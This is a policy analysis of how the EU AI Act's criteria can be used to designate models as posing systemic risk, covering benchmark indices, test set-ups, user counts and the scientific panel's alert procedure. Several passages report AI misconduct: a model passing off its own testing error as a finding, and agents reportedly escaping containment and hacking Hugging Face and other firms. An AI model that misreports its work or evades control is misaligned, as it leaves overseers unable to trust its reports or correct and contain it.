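Critics object that benchmarks stop being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Under Epoch's formula, a model with an index score of 166 should get about 98.7% on the older reasoning test ARC-AGI, which has a difficulty of 145.4 and an α of 0.21, while a model with an index score of 174 should get about 99.8%. The eight-point difference in capability changes the test score by only about one percentage point, which a few badly written questions could hide. In the JRC trial, o3-mini already scored 97% on HumanEval and 95% on MATH level 5.

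The usual response when models master existing benchmarks is to add harder ones, but even updating them every six months may be too slow. When the foundation ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, a test based on unfamiliar interactive environments, in March 2026, leading models scored below 1%. By September, OpenAI was reporting 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra. An index such as Epoch's helps because it links old and new benchmarks through models tested on both, but it still needs some tests that are difficult for the best models.

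Contamination can also inflate scores. If the questions or close copies of them are in the training data, a model can do well by remembering the answers. Developers can also train specifically for the skills that a popular benchmark rewards. Epoch AI reports some evidence that developers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so the index may understate how far those models are behind closed ones. This matters especially for models below the compute threshold, since a small model trained for the tests could appear to match the leading models when it is less capable.

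Public questions let providers test their own models, as the JRC method requires, but they also make contamination easier. Hobbhahn and colleagues propose that the authority also hold hidden questions. A provider could calculate its likely position from the public benchmark, while the Commission would rely on the hidden one for a contested decision. New questions would not solve every quality problem. In October, Epoch published verdicts on four benchmarks, verifying one and finding three flawed. It lacked enough information to judge another four.

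### How the test set-up changes the score

The same model can get very different results depending on its prompts, tools and time limits. In an extreme case from the JRC trial, a badly chosen output limit repeatedly cut off DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, before it gave an answer. It came third from last with a score of −2.66, which reflected the limit more than the model's ability.

The latest models' results on ARC-AGI-3 show the same effect. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with an adapter that OpenAI used to preserve the model's reasoning from one step to the next. MindStudio, a software company, notes that this may reflect how people use the model in OpenAI's products, but that OpenAI compared the result with those of older models tested under less favourable conditions. In November, ARC Prize verified a score of 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra in a set-up adapted for OpenAI's models. The model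 scored 70.3% in the standard set-up.

*Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard set-up. It beats GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine percentage points when both use that set-up, but appears to trail it by 21 when only GPT-6.2 Astra has the adapted one. In the JRC trial formula, a change of 30 percentage points on one benchmark would move a model's overall score by 0.6 to 1.0. For comparison, the overall scores of GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 differed by 0.84.

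Hobbhahn and colleagues reply that the authority needs to compare models, not find each one's best possible performance. They would give every agent the same basic tools: a command line, a way to run Python code and an editor. Identical tools make the test repeatable, but they can be unfair to a model trained to work with different ones.

Benchmark results can also depend on how much computation a model uses to answer. Many models let users set how long the model reasons before answering. According to *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, Epoch uses each model's best result on each benchmark, while the paper's alternative index scores every reasoning setting separately. The best result is more relevant to designation, since someone planning an attack can choose the highest setting. But the Commission should then compare it with the leading models' best results.

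When a designation is contested, the safest approach is to test the candidate and the reference models twice, once with standard tools and once with the best publicly available set-up for each model. If the candidate matches the reference models in both tests, its provider can hardly attribute the result to how the models were tested. If it matches them only with its best set-up, the Commission can still rely on that result, provided ordinary users can access the same set-up. A good result on uncontaminated questions shows that the model can do the tasks, but a bad one may only mean that the testers ran it poorly.

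Changes in set-up also complicate comparisons over time. The Remote Labor Index measures how often human judges consider an agent's work on real freelance projects at least as good as a paid professional's. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index was released, and Claude Fable 5 later scored 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The newer models also had stronger scaffolding (the software around the model), which may explain some of the gain.

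### Equal scores and unequal work

Even models with the same index score can differ considerably in practice. In October 2026, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2, although the two were roughly tied at the top of Epoch's index. None of the six models in that test met the employee standard on any task.

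Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why benchmark results differ from performance on real work. Benchmarks often contain only tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train for them. The models did better on clearly defined tasks such as coding than on those that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little space for their answers, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. GPT-6 Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities.

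A provider contesting designation might use such results to argue that its model ties with the leaders on an index but is much worse at real work. Showing that the model fails to meet a human standard would not help, because the Act compares models with other models, and the leading models also fail that standard. Being 17 points behind Fable 5.2 would not be enough either, since GPT-6.2 Astra is equally far behind and is plainly among the most advanced models. The provider would have to show that its model falls below the whole leading group.

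Eleven tasks from one research organisation, graded by its own staff, are not enough to set a general cut-off. They are more useful for checking a close result, particularly on autonomy. If a model trained below the threshold matched the leading models on exam questions but repeatedly failed long tasks that they could finish, the Commission would have good reason to doubt that it was as capable.

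## Business users and end-users as evidence of reach

Criteria (f) and (g) in Annex XIII concern how many people a model affects, which benchmarks of its capabilities don't measure. Under criterion (f), a model is presumed to have a high market impact once it has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Criterion (g) is the number of registered end-users.

### What 10,000 business users establish

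The presumption in point (f) is much weaker than the compute presumption. A developer whose model reaches 10,000 business users doesn't have to notify anyone, and the model isn't automatically classified as posing systemic risk. The Commission no longer has to prove that the model has a high impact on the market, but it must still make the rest of the case for designation.

A model with too few business users to trigger the presumption, such as 9,000, may still have a high impact on the market, but the Commission would need other evidence of it. The annex does not say whether a provider can rebut the presumption, but a provider could probably still argue that its customers had opened accounts and hardly used them.

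That argument matters because the wording in Mishcon de Reya's copy of the annex is "made available to", not "used by". If a cloud company with 50,000 business customers in the Union adds a model to its catalogue, point (f), read literally, applies that same day, before any customer has tried the model. A narrower reading would count only businesses that had signed up for that model. The annex does not define "registered" or "business user", or specify a period for the count. Point (g) is looser still because it does not limit the count to the Union.

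### The same number in the Digital Markets Act

Legislators probably took the figure from the European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (2022), which regulates "gatekeepers", the large companies whose platforms connect businesses with their customers. It uses the same number and the same phrase, "business users established in the Union". A company is a gatekeeper if it meets three requirements, each with its own presumption:

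| Requirement | When the Commission presumes it |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the internal market | Union turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same service in at least three member states |
| An important gateway between businesses and end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the Union |
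| An entrenched and durable position | Those user numbers in each of the last three years |

Under that law, 10,000 business users are never enough alone, and they do not count as evidence of market impact, which is shown by a company's turnover or market value. Under the AI Act, 10,000 business users are enough to establish a high impact on the market, without any minimum number of end-users or any financial test.

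The figure is also low. The Union has more than 30 million businesses, so 10,000 is roughly one in 3,000. The Digital Markets Act's definition of business users includes individuals acting in a professional capacity. If the Commission applied that definition to models, a freelance translator who used one to serve clients would count as much as a bank. A moderately successful start-up could reach 10,000 such customers without noticeably affecting the Union's economy.

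The European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) describes how the Commission has applied the number. Meta removed business users from its classified ads service, Marketplace, and asked the Commission to stop treating Marketplace as a gatekeeper service. The Commission agreed in April 2025 because Marketplace had fewer than 10,000 active business users in 2024. Apple Ads and Apple Maps met the thresholds, but the Commission accepted in February 2026 that neither was an important gateway. A company can therefore change its count by changing who may use a service, and the Commission may decide not to designate a service even when its count is high.

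The Digital Markets Act also has detailed counting rules, which the AI Act lacks. A company counts each business only once per service per year, normally by account. It must explain any risk of counting too many or too few, and the Commission can demand a different measure if it doubts the result. The meaning of "business user" varies with the service. For a search engine, it includes every business whose website is in the index, while for a cloud service it means businesses that provide their own services on the company's infrastructure. The cloud definition comes closest to describing a company that builds a product on an AI model. The Commission could adopt similar rules for models through its power to specify the Annex XIII criteria.

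### Small biases and many users

In an October 2025 study of reach, Röttger and colleagues give a reason to count users and a method for doing so. They define reach as the number of people who interact directly with a particular model by giving it an input and getting a response. This includes typing a question into a chatbot, uploading a document for analysis, or calling the model from a program. It excludes indirect exposure, such as reading an article without knowing that a model wrote it or having a spam filter sort one's email. If indirect exposure counted, almost everyone online would be within the reach of every major model, and the measure could not distinguish between models.

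The harm that concerns them is the accumulation of small biases, such as a political slant. They give three other examples:

- A model that fills its stories with gender stereotypes could reinforce them.
- A model that assumes American customs could make cultures more alike and serve other users less well.
- A model that gives misleading answers about climate change could spread misconceptions.

A model with more users can do more harm even if it is no more capable. Suppose a slanted answer changes the opinion of one user in 1,000. The model would change 20 minds if it had 20,000 users and 50,000 if it had 50 million. This harm comes from ordinary use, whereas the dangers of very capable models depend more on misuse. A developer therefore has to examine everyday answers for bias as well as test whether the model would help an attacker.

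Röttger and colleagues concede that reach alone "does not plausibly cause catastrophes", but regard the lesser harm from bias as almost certain. Their evidence for this certainty is weaker than their evidence for the scale, because they cite no measurements of how much biased answers change people's views. The total effect could be small if users ignore the bias or encounter opposing views elsewhere.

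They also leave out models in critical settings. A model that 300 hospitals use for diagnosis may have few users and still affect millions of patients, but by their definition its reach is small.

### How to count a model's users

The right measure depends on how people get access to the model. Many use an interface, such as a website or a phone app. Others use an application programming interface (API), through which a company's software sends requests to the model automatically. Röttger and colleagues propose three counts:

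- For interfaces with accounts, the number of registered users who send more than N requests to the model in a given period.
- For interfaces without accounts, the number of internet addresses that send more than N requests. This is less accurate, because one person may use several addresses.
- For APIs, the number of account holders who make more than N requests.

They would set the period at a month, with N high enough to exclude people who try a model once (above 1) but low enough to include casual users. For APIs, they count account holders because one customer can create many access keys or send millions of requests. The API figure can still be far too low, since one account holder may run an app with a million users, so the app's operator would have to report its users as well.

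Röttger and colleagues reject public data, although it would be easier to collect. Downloads, likes, news coverage and search trends show that a model is popular, but not how many people use it in a given month, how many of them are in the Union, or when usage has fallen. Download figures do not exist for closed models, and a developer's supporters or rivals could easily inflate the number of online mentions.

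The AI Act classifies models, but survey respondents, even those who know that they use ChatGPT, rarely know which version of which model answers them. The authority would also have to survey a large sample in every member state, perhaps monthly, to notice when a model crossed a threshold.

### Monthly reports from hosts

Röttger and colleagues conclude that the companies serving a model to users have to supply the figures. Each month, every such company would send the authority a simple spreadsheet with a row for each general-purpose model and a column for each of the three counts. The authority would then add up each model's figures across all companies. The duty would apply whether or not the company developed the model, and would cover private services such as a chatbot on a company's internal network.

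Small hosts would be exempt, with size measured by the total number of people using any general-purpose model through the host, because a company with few employees can serve a large public. A host in the scheme would keep reporting until it could show that it had fallen below the limit.

Two thresholds therefore have to be set. The reporting threshold determines which hosts send figures, and the trigger threshold determines when a model's total reach counts as relevant to systemic risk. Röttger and colleagues expect a few hosts to serve most users and a few models to attract most of the demand. They suggest setting the reporting threshold to cover, for example, 90% of users or the 100 largest hosts. They think this threshold would probably be in the thousands of users and bring in hundreds of hosts. The trigger threshold should cover only the most widely used models, perhaps those with millions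 of users.

Nobody can set either figure precisely yet, because there is little public information on how many people in the Union use each model. Röttger and colleagues would start the reports several months before the thresholds are set, so that the authority could base the thresholds on real data.

A trigger in the millions fits the concern about accumulated bias much better than the annex's 10,000 business users. The two figures measure different things, since a business may serve a million people or only its owner. But 10,000 small firms with a few staff each would be far below the scale that worries Röttger and colleagues.

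The larger obstacle is that the AI Act may not allow the Commission to require these reports, a question they do not address. The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on the models' providers, and a cloud company that only hosts another developer's model is not normally that model's provider. The Commission could ask hosts to report voluntarily, but a compulsory monthly scheme would probably need new legislation.

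### One model with four kinds of access

Suppose a developer releases an open-weight model and also offers it to consumers in its own app. Two cloud hosts, A and B, offer the model to businesses, and other businesses download it and run it on their own servers. A large retailer uses the model through cloud host A in a shopping assistant. All the figures are invented and cover one month in the Union.

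| Access to the model | Businesses | People | Monthly count under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's app | 0 | 2,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Cloud host A, API | 7,000 | See retailer | 7,000 |
| Cloud host B, API | 5,000 | Negligible | 5,000 |
| Retailer's assistant, through host A | Already in A's 7,000 | 5,000,000 | 5,000,000 |
| Downloads on companies' own servers | 4,000 | 400,000 | 0 |

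The two cloud hosts together report 12,000 business customers, which is enough for the presumption in point (f). But 3,000 businesses have accounts with both hosts, so there are only 9,000 different businesses, which is not enough. Another 4,000 businesses run downloaded copies and use neither host, so the true total is 13,000, which is enough again. The developer's own records list no business users.

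The number of people is easier to estimate. If 500,000 people use both the developer's app and the retailer's assistant, the model has 6.9 million different users. The proposed reports add up to 7,012,000 because they include those 500,000 people twice and leave out the 400,000 employees of companies that run their own copies. Those companies are exempt from reporting because each has only about 100 users. The two errors nearly cancel out, but only by chance. If the retailer did not report, the total would fall to 2,012,000 and leave out about 70% of the model's users.

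Röttger and colleagues consider the effect of double counting negligible. That is reasonable for a trigger in the millions, where a 10% error would rarely matter, but less so for the annex's trigger of 10,000 business users, because many companies buy from more than one cloud provider. In the example, adding the two hosts' figures overstates the number of cloud customers by a third.

### Why registration suits open-weight models badly

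Both criteria refer to "registered" users, which makes sense when a developer controls access to its model and every customer has an account. But anyone can download an open-weight model, often without registering, and pass it on, so the developer may never learn who runs it. One download can serve a single hobbyist or a company with 5,000 employees, and an automated system may download the same files hundreds of times.

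An open-weight model can therefore have as many business users as a closed competitor but far fewer registered ones. If the Commission counted only accounts with the developer, the presumption might never apply to a model that thousands of companies use. The annex does not specify with whom users must be registered, so the Commission could also count accounts with cloud hosts. This would reduce the gap but still miss companies that run their own copies.

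Röttger and colleagues exclude individuals who run a model only for themselves, because such users would hardly affect a total in the millions. They want to include companies' internal services, but the exemption for small hosts would leave out many of these. The Commission would also have to decide how to treat modified versions. If developers publish 50 adaptations of an open-weight model, each may have few users even though all 50 are based on the same model.

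The Commission can still find that an open-weight model has a high impact on the market without relying on the presumption, using evidence such as hosts' figures and surveys of businesses. Downloads could support such a finding but would be weak evidence alone.

### ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act

The number of users matters more under the Digital Services Act than under the AI Act. The Digital Services Act sets a threshold of 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of the Union's population, and requires search engines to publish their user numbers at least every six months, as the legal news service Out-Law explains.

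OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT cover only its web search function. The Decoder's *ChatGPT Search reaches approximately 41 million monthly users in the EU* reported 11.2 million monthly users as of October 2024 and 41.3 million for the six months to March 2025. The number had reached 120.4 million by October 2025, according to Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could be included in platforms subject to DSA*. Search Engine Journal reported 159.1 million when the Commission made its decision in August 2026. The latest figure, in OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*, is 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, more than four times the threshold.

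The European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). The additional duties, which apply from January 2027, include assessing and reducing risks to elections, fundamental rights, public security, minors and users' wellbeing. This designation does not place OpenAI's models in the AI Act's systemic-risk category.

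The decision came about ten months after OpenAI had published a figure well above 45 million. The delay was about whether an AI assistant could count as a search engine at all, a debate described in *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues*, an analysis by the law firm Slaughter and May. The Commission eventually called ChatGPT a "hybrid service". Even a precise numerical threshold can therefore leave room for dispute about what the law covers, just as the AI Act leaves room for dispute about which models are general-purpose.

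The Commission can't simply apply OpenAI's figures to the AI Act. OpenAI states that it calculated the average only to comply with the Digital Services Act and that nobody should rely on it for other purposes. The average also omits people who use ChatGPT without searching the web, so it covers only some of ChatGPT's users (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*). More importantly, ChatGPT runs on several models, which OpenAI regularly replaces, so the figure of 185.6 million does not show how many people used any one model.

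Other services have trouble producing a reliable number. DuckDuckGo's *Digital Services Act (EU 2022/2065)* estimates that Duck.ai, the company's AI chat service, had 0.6 million monthly users in the Union in June 2026, with a margin of error of 618,000, which is larger than the estimate. An error of that size doesn't matter when the threshold is 45 million, but it would make the figure useless for a much lower threshold.

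### Whether reach would dilute the regime

Röttger and colleagues themselves raise the main objection to using reach, which is that it could distract from the most dangerous models. They add that the authority would need experts on social bias as well as on weapons and cyberattacks, and that rules on bias could be politically contentious.

The duties themselves partly support the objection. Röttger and colleagues examined the third draft of the code of practice, the latest available when they wrote. Its four main systemic risks all came from advanced capabilities, while discrimination and risks to democracy were secondary. Measures such as protecting a model's parameters from theft do little to reduce political bias. A small developer with a popular but mediocre model could spend heavily on security without making the model's answers any less biased.

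Röttger and colleagues reply that most of the duties in the draft are general enough to cover bias. For example, a provider has to document its risk assessments and the measures it takes, and could evaluate political bias alongside dangerous capabilities. This shows that the duties could help once a model is in the category, but not that they are the best way to deal with bias.

The Digital Services Act already covers part of the problem. OpenAI must now assess ChatGPT's effects on public debate, and Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the assessment could extend to the chat function as a "related system". But that law applies to individual services. If 200 companies each built an assistant on the same model and attracted 1 million users, the model could influence up to 200 million people without any service reaching the law's threshold of 45 million. Regulators would detect this reach only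 under a rule that counts the model's users.

The objection is convincing against a test based only on reach, which would also conflict with the Act's definition of systemic risk. It is much weaker when reach is one criterion among seven. If the Commission reserved the criterion for models with millions of users, it would affect few providers, and the Commission would still need strong evidence on the other criteria to designate a weak model. Reach could also help the Commission decide which of several similarly capable models to examine first, since a dangerous flaw in a model with 20 million users would usually put more people at risk than the same flaw in one with 2,000.

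## Qualified alerts from the scientific panel

The AI Office could easily miss a capable model that has low training compute and few users, because the Commission does not expect a notification from the model's provider. Independent scientists may notice such a model first, and the scientific panel can then warn the AI Office through a qualified alert.

### The panel's members

Under *Article 68*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the panel's tasks include alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks, advising it on which models to classify as posing systemic risk, and helping to develop benchmarks. The experts may not take instructions from anyone when performing these tasks.

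*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets the detailed rules for the panel. Members serve for two years and can serve again. The panel should include one to three nationals from each EU country and from each of Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that qualified candidates apply. Nationals of these 30 countries must make up at least four-fifths of the panel, so no more than 12 of 60 members can come from elsewhere.

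The Commission announced the appointment of 60 experts on 1 June 2026 in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). The Commission's list of members includes 11 from outside the 30 countries, among them nationals of Canada, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. Every EU country has at least one member, but Liechtenstein has none. Most of the experts work in academia. The panel includes Marius Hobbhahn and Lorenzo Pacchiardi, who each co-wrote one of the Joint Research Centre's studies on measuring capabilities and generality. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair.

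During their term, members may not work for a provider of AI systems or general-purpose models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare past ties, but these do not automatically disqualify them. The form in the European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest for the Establishment of a Scientific Panel* (2025) covers jobs, consultancy and research funding over the previous five years, as well as current investments. The Commission publishes the declarations.

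The same call sought expertise in eight areas, including measuring training compute and verifying companies' claims about it. This expertise would be useful for a model whose declared compute is just below the threshold.

The Commission can also appoint panel members to evaluate a model on its behalf, without the open call it normally needs for other experts. When it does, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to consider any contracts those members had with providers over at least the previous 12 months. The model's provider can object to an evaluator it thinks lacks independence.

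### How an alert reaches the AI Office

The procedure comes partly from Article 90 of the Act and partly from the implementing regulation of 2025:

1. Members can start preparing an alert at any time on their own initiative. They do not need the Commission's permission.
2. They gather evidence, for example by testing the model. If at least three members want a hearing with outside stakeholders, the chair may ask the panel's secretariat to organise one. The secretariat must publish the conclusions.
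3. They write the alert. It must give a point of contact for the provider, describe the relevant facts and explain the reasons for the alert. It must also include any other information the panel considers relevant.
4. The panel votes. The alert needs the support of a simple majority of all members, which is 31 of 60.
5. The panel sends the alert through a secure interface, where it can later correct or withdraw it.
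6. The AI Office has two weeks from receiving a complete alert to decide whether to request information from the provider, evaluate the model or request corrective measures. If it decides to do none of these, it must close the alert. Before it acts, it has to inform the AI Board, which represents the member states.

The AI Office can extend the two-week limit by asking the panel for more information at any time before it decides. The alert then counts as incomplete until the panel supplies that information. If the AI Office asks a question on day 13 and the panel answers on day 23, the decision may not be due until day 37, two weeks after the answer.

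The AI Office also doesn't have to explain why it closes an alert, although it must give reasons when it refuses a request for a provider's data. The secretariat must publish the panel's opinions and recommendations, but the regulation does not mention publishing alerts. The public may therefore never learn that the panel issued an alert and the AI Office closed it.

Alerts may also be discouraged because the Commission pays members only for tasks the AI Office has requested. Experts who spend weeks testing an obscure model on their own initiative do so unpaid. The AI Office and the Joint Research Centre jointly run the panel's secretariat, so the panel depends for administrative support on the office it is supposed to alert.

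### The missing reference in Article 52(4)

Under the European Commission's text of Article 90(1), the panel can issue an alert when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" (point (a)) or meets the conditions in Article 51 for the systemic-risk category (point (b)).

Under Article 52(4), in the European Commission's consolidated text, the Commission may designate a model on its own initiative or following an alert under Article 90(1)(a). The provision does not mention alerts under point (b), though one would expect these to be the usual way to prompt a designation.

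Suppose a start-up's model, trained with 4 × 10^24 FLOP, matches the leading models on benchmarks. Those results would support an alert that the model meets the Article 51 conditions. For an alert about a concrete risk, the panel would need evidence of a particular danger, such as tests in which the model broke into a computer network like those used in hospitals. That evidence takes longer to collect and may not exist soon after release.

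The omission is probably a drafting mistake, since *Recital 163* lists both kinds of suspicion as grounds for alerts that lead to follow-ups. *Article 91* contains a similar mistake. It places the panel's tasks in Article 68(2), which covers the selection of experts, when they are in Article 68(3). The Commission's implementing regulation cites the correct paragraph.

Some evidence suggests that the legislators meant Article 52(4) to refer only to alerts about a concrete risk. *Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, also refers only to these alerts when it deals with evaluations of systemic risks, but it covers models already in the systemic-risk category, for which an alert about classification would have little purpose. The legislators could have corrected Article 52(4) in the Digital Omnibus of July 2026 but did not.

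Article 90(1)(b) has another problem. A model meets the condition in Article 51(1)(b) only once the Commission has decided that it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Under a literal reading, the panel therefore could not suspect a model of meeting that condition before the decision that its alert was supposed to prompt. It could suspect only that the model had high-impact capabilities under Article 51(1)(a). Recital 163 suggests a more sensible reading, in which the panel need only suspect that the model meets the criteria that "would lead to" classification.

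Neither problem is likely to stop a designation. The Commission can act on its own initiative, so it can use the evidence in any alert and present the decision as its own. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026), an overview of the panel's powers, treats either kind of alert as a possible route to designation, which is correct in practice.

The Commission would create an unnecessary legal risk only if it formally based its decision on an alert under Article 90(1)(b), because the provider could then argue that Article 52(4) does not allow designation on that basis. The panel can help avoid this risk by citing both grounds in Article 90(1) whenever it has evidence for both.

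### No deadline for designation

Article 19 of the implementing regulation does not list designation among the steps the AI Office can take after an alert. Read literally, it would require the AI Office to close an alert so thorough that no further information was needed, even while the Commission was preparing to designate the model. Closing the alert would not prevent the designation, because an implementing regulation cannot take away a power that the Act grants.

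The two-week deadline does not apply to designation, which is a more serious problem than the missing reference in Article 52(4). The AI Office could send the provider one request for information within two weeks, and the Commission could then take a year to decide whether to designate the model. By then the model would probably no longer match the most capable ones. The Commission can also act on its own initiative, but it has no deadline for doing that either.

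The panel keeps some influence after an alert. If the AI Office takes one of the listed measures, the secretariat must appoint a rapporteur, who leads the work, and two contributors to advise the Commission on that measure. They could press for a designation but could not set a deadline for the Commission's decision.

### Getting data from a provider

The panel can ask the Commission to demand documents from a company but cannot demand them itself. Under the implementing regulation, only a rapporteur can make the request, and at least one third of the panel's members (20 of 60) must authorise it. The rapporteur has to show that a refusal would make the task impossible and that the request covers no more than the task requires. The AI Office must decide within two weeks of a complete request, taking trade secrets into account.

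The request must also serve one of the panel's tasks under Article 68(3), and preparing an alert almost certainly qualifies. The first task listed there is alerting the AI Office to possible systemic risks "in accordance with Article 90". Recital 163 describes the two grounds for alerts and then states that the panel can request data to carry out "those tasks". The implementing regulation mentions qualified alerts "or other tasks", which implies that an alert is a task. Elsewhere it lists Article 68(3) and Article 90 separately, as if they covered different work, but this is weak evidence against the plain words of the Act.

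The need for a rapporteur is a bigger obstacle. Members can start an alert without the Commission, but the Commission "may" appoint a rapporteur, which means it does not have to. In its call for experts, the Commission foresaw rapporteurs for qualified alerts, so it probably intends to appoint them. Without a rapporteur, the members preparing the alert could not request data, even if the whole panel supported them.

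If the request succeeds, only the rapporteur and contributors may see the documents. If there are two contributors and all three experts vote for the alert, it still needs the support of at least 28 other members who have not seen the provider's data. Confidentiality rules may limit how much the three can tell them.

The panel's limited access is a serious handicap mainly when a company offers its model to only a few selected customers. Experts can download an open-weight model and test it thoroughly, and they can run benchmarks on a closed model through its public interface. An alert requires only a reason to suspect, so strong performance on such tests may be enough. The provider's data is more important for facts that outside tests do not reveal, such as training compute or internal safety test results, but the Commission can request that information itself after an alert.

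### The panel's first months

Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU Commission counts on scientific advisers to bridge AI models’ enforcement gap* that the Commission originally planned to rely on alerts from August 2025 until it gained its full investigative powers a year later. The plan was legally doubtful because Article 90 did not apply until August 2026. It was also impossible for most of that year because the Commission did not appoint the panel until June 2026, almost nine months after applications closed.

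The panel's first prominent work concerned AI agents that had escaped their developers' control. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that agents from the two companies had hacked the AI company Hugging Face and three other firms. On 9 October the panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, where they discussed the incidents, how well people can monitor models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable ones. Three days later, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (Inside IT, 2026) reported that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic.

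The panel then contributed questions to the AI Office's information requests, as the Commission reported in *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had breached containment, including whether the incidents had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. In early December, Stanciuc reported that the Commission was assessing the replies.

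The panel can therefore influence an investigation without issuing an alert. Because the AI Office sent the requests as its own, the experts did not need the support of 20 members that an alert requires. But the requests concerned safety incidents at two of the best-known AI companies, so they are little evidence that the panel would notice a capable model from an obscure developer.

On 23 November the panel met in person for the first time. The AI Office reported on its first enforcement actions, and members could propose topics for future work. The panel discussed initial work on evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation and socio-technical risks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The European Commission's account does not list classification or compute thresholds as separate topics, although better evaluations would help identify models for designation.

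The Commission had not announced any qualified alert by late November. The rules do not require alerts to be published, so the panel may have issued one confidentially, but nothing in the Commission's accounts of the panel's meetings suggests that it did.

The panel's rules of procedure are also missing from the European Commission's page about the panel, last updated on 5 November. The secretariat must publish the rules without undue delay once the panel adopts them. The Advisory Forum, which represents companies and civil society, adopted its own rules on 16 November, as Uuk reported. The AI Board endorsed new rules two days later, according to the European Commission's *AI Board holds its tenth meeting* (2026).

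The rules matter for alerts because they must cover voting, including by "silence procedure", in which a proposal normally passes unless members object before a deadline. If the panel could adopt alerts this way, members who did not reply would no longer count against an alert. But an alert needs a decision by a majority of the members, and a provider might argue that members who did not reply did not vote in favour.

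### Whether an alert should need a majority

Without a silence procedure, the majority requirement is hard to meet. If 45 members vote and 30 support an alert, it fails by one vote, even though two-thirds of those voting supported it.

The European Commission justifies the requirement by citing the "relevance and possible implications" of an alert for the provider. An alert can lead to an investigation, and news of one could damage a company even if the suspicion proved wrong. Majority support also makes an alert harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few experts with an unusual view of AI risk.

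The AI Office's limited staff is another reason to set a high bar for alerts. Only 40 of its 140 employees worked on AI safety in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If each of the 60 experts could issue alerts alone, the same small staff might have to assess several weak alerts at once, each within two weeks.

A majority vote fits poorly with the low standard of proof in Article 90. The panel needs only a "reason to suspect" a risk, and the AI Office then investigates whether the suspicion is correct. Requiring 31 experts to agree makes the first step look more like a final decision. A majority is especially hard to reach on specialised risks. For example, only a few members may know enough about virology to recognise that a model is dangerous, and they would have to persuade more than two dozen others who work on different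 subjects.

The vote may also take time. The panel held only two regular meetings and one special meeting between its appointment in June and late November. If it voted on alerts only at meetings, an alert about a model that matches the leaders for only about seven months could be pending for much of that time.

Critics of the requirement can also cite Article 68(5), which requires the Commission to make rules for "the scientific panel and its members" to issue alerts. This wording suggests the legislators did not necessarily expect the whole panel to decide. However, Article 90(1) gives the power to issue alerts to the panel, and members can still start alerts themselves, so the majority requirement is probably lawful.

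The requirement does less harm than it otherwise would because a minority of members can still write to the AI Office informally, and the Commission can designate the model on its own initiative. But the AI Office can more easily ignore an informal letter, which does not oblige it to decide anything within two weeks.

A threshold of one third would be a better compromise. The Commission already considers 20 members enough to support a request for a company's confidential data, and a suspicion shared by 20 independent experts is enough reason for the AI Office to spend two weeks on it. The Commission could make this change by amending the implementing regulation, without amending the Act itself, but a committee of member states would first have to give its opinion.

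## Designation on the Commission's own initiative

The Commission can designate a model without an alert from the scientific panel. Article 52, in the European Commission's text, gives the Commission two powers to do this, only one of which depends on Annex XIII.

The last sentence of Article 52(1) lets the Commission designate a model that presents systemic risks if nobody has notified the Commission of it. Mishcon de Reya's copy of Recital 113 refers to a model that already "meets the requirements" for the systemic-risk category, and designation under this power confirms that existing status. Under Article 52(4), by contrast, the Commission applies the Annex XIII criteria, and its decision puts the model in the category.

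| | Unnotified model, Article 52(1) | Annex XIII criteria, Article 52(4) |
|---|---|---|
| What the Commission has to show | High-impact capabilities, and no notification | Capabilities or an impact equivalent to those of the most advanced models |
| Role of training compute | Above 10^25 FLOP, the presumption applies | One of seven criteria |
| Fault by the provider | Usual, but not necessary | None |
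| When the additional duties begin | When the model met the condition, if the provider should have notified | When the Commission informs the provider |
| Right to request reassessment | None in Article 52(5) | After six months |

The last row follows from the wording of Article 52(5), which gives the right to request reassessment only to providers whose models the Commission designated "pursuant to paragraph 4". A provider designated under Article 52(1) could still send a late notification and argue, under Article 52(2), that its model exceptionally presents no systemic risks. If that failed, the provider would have to rely on the Commission choosing to reopen the matter.

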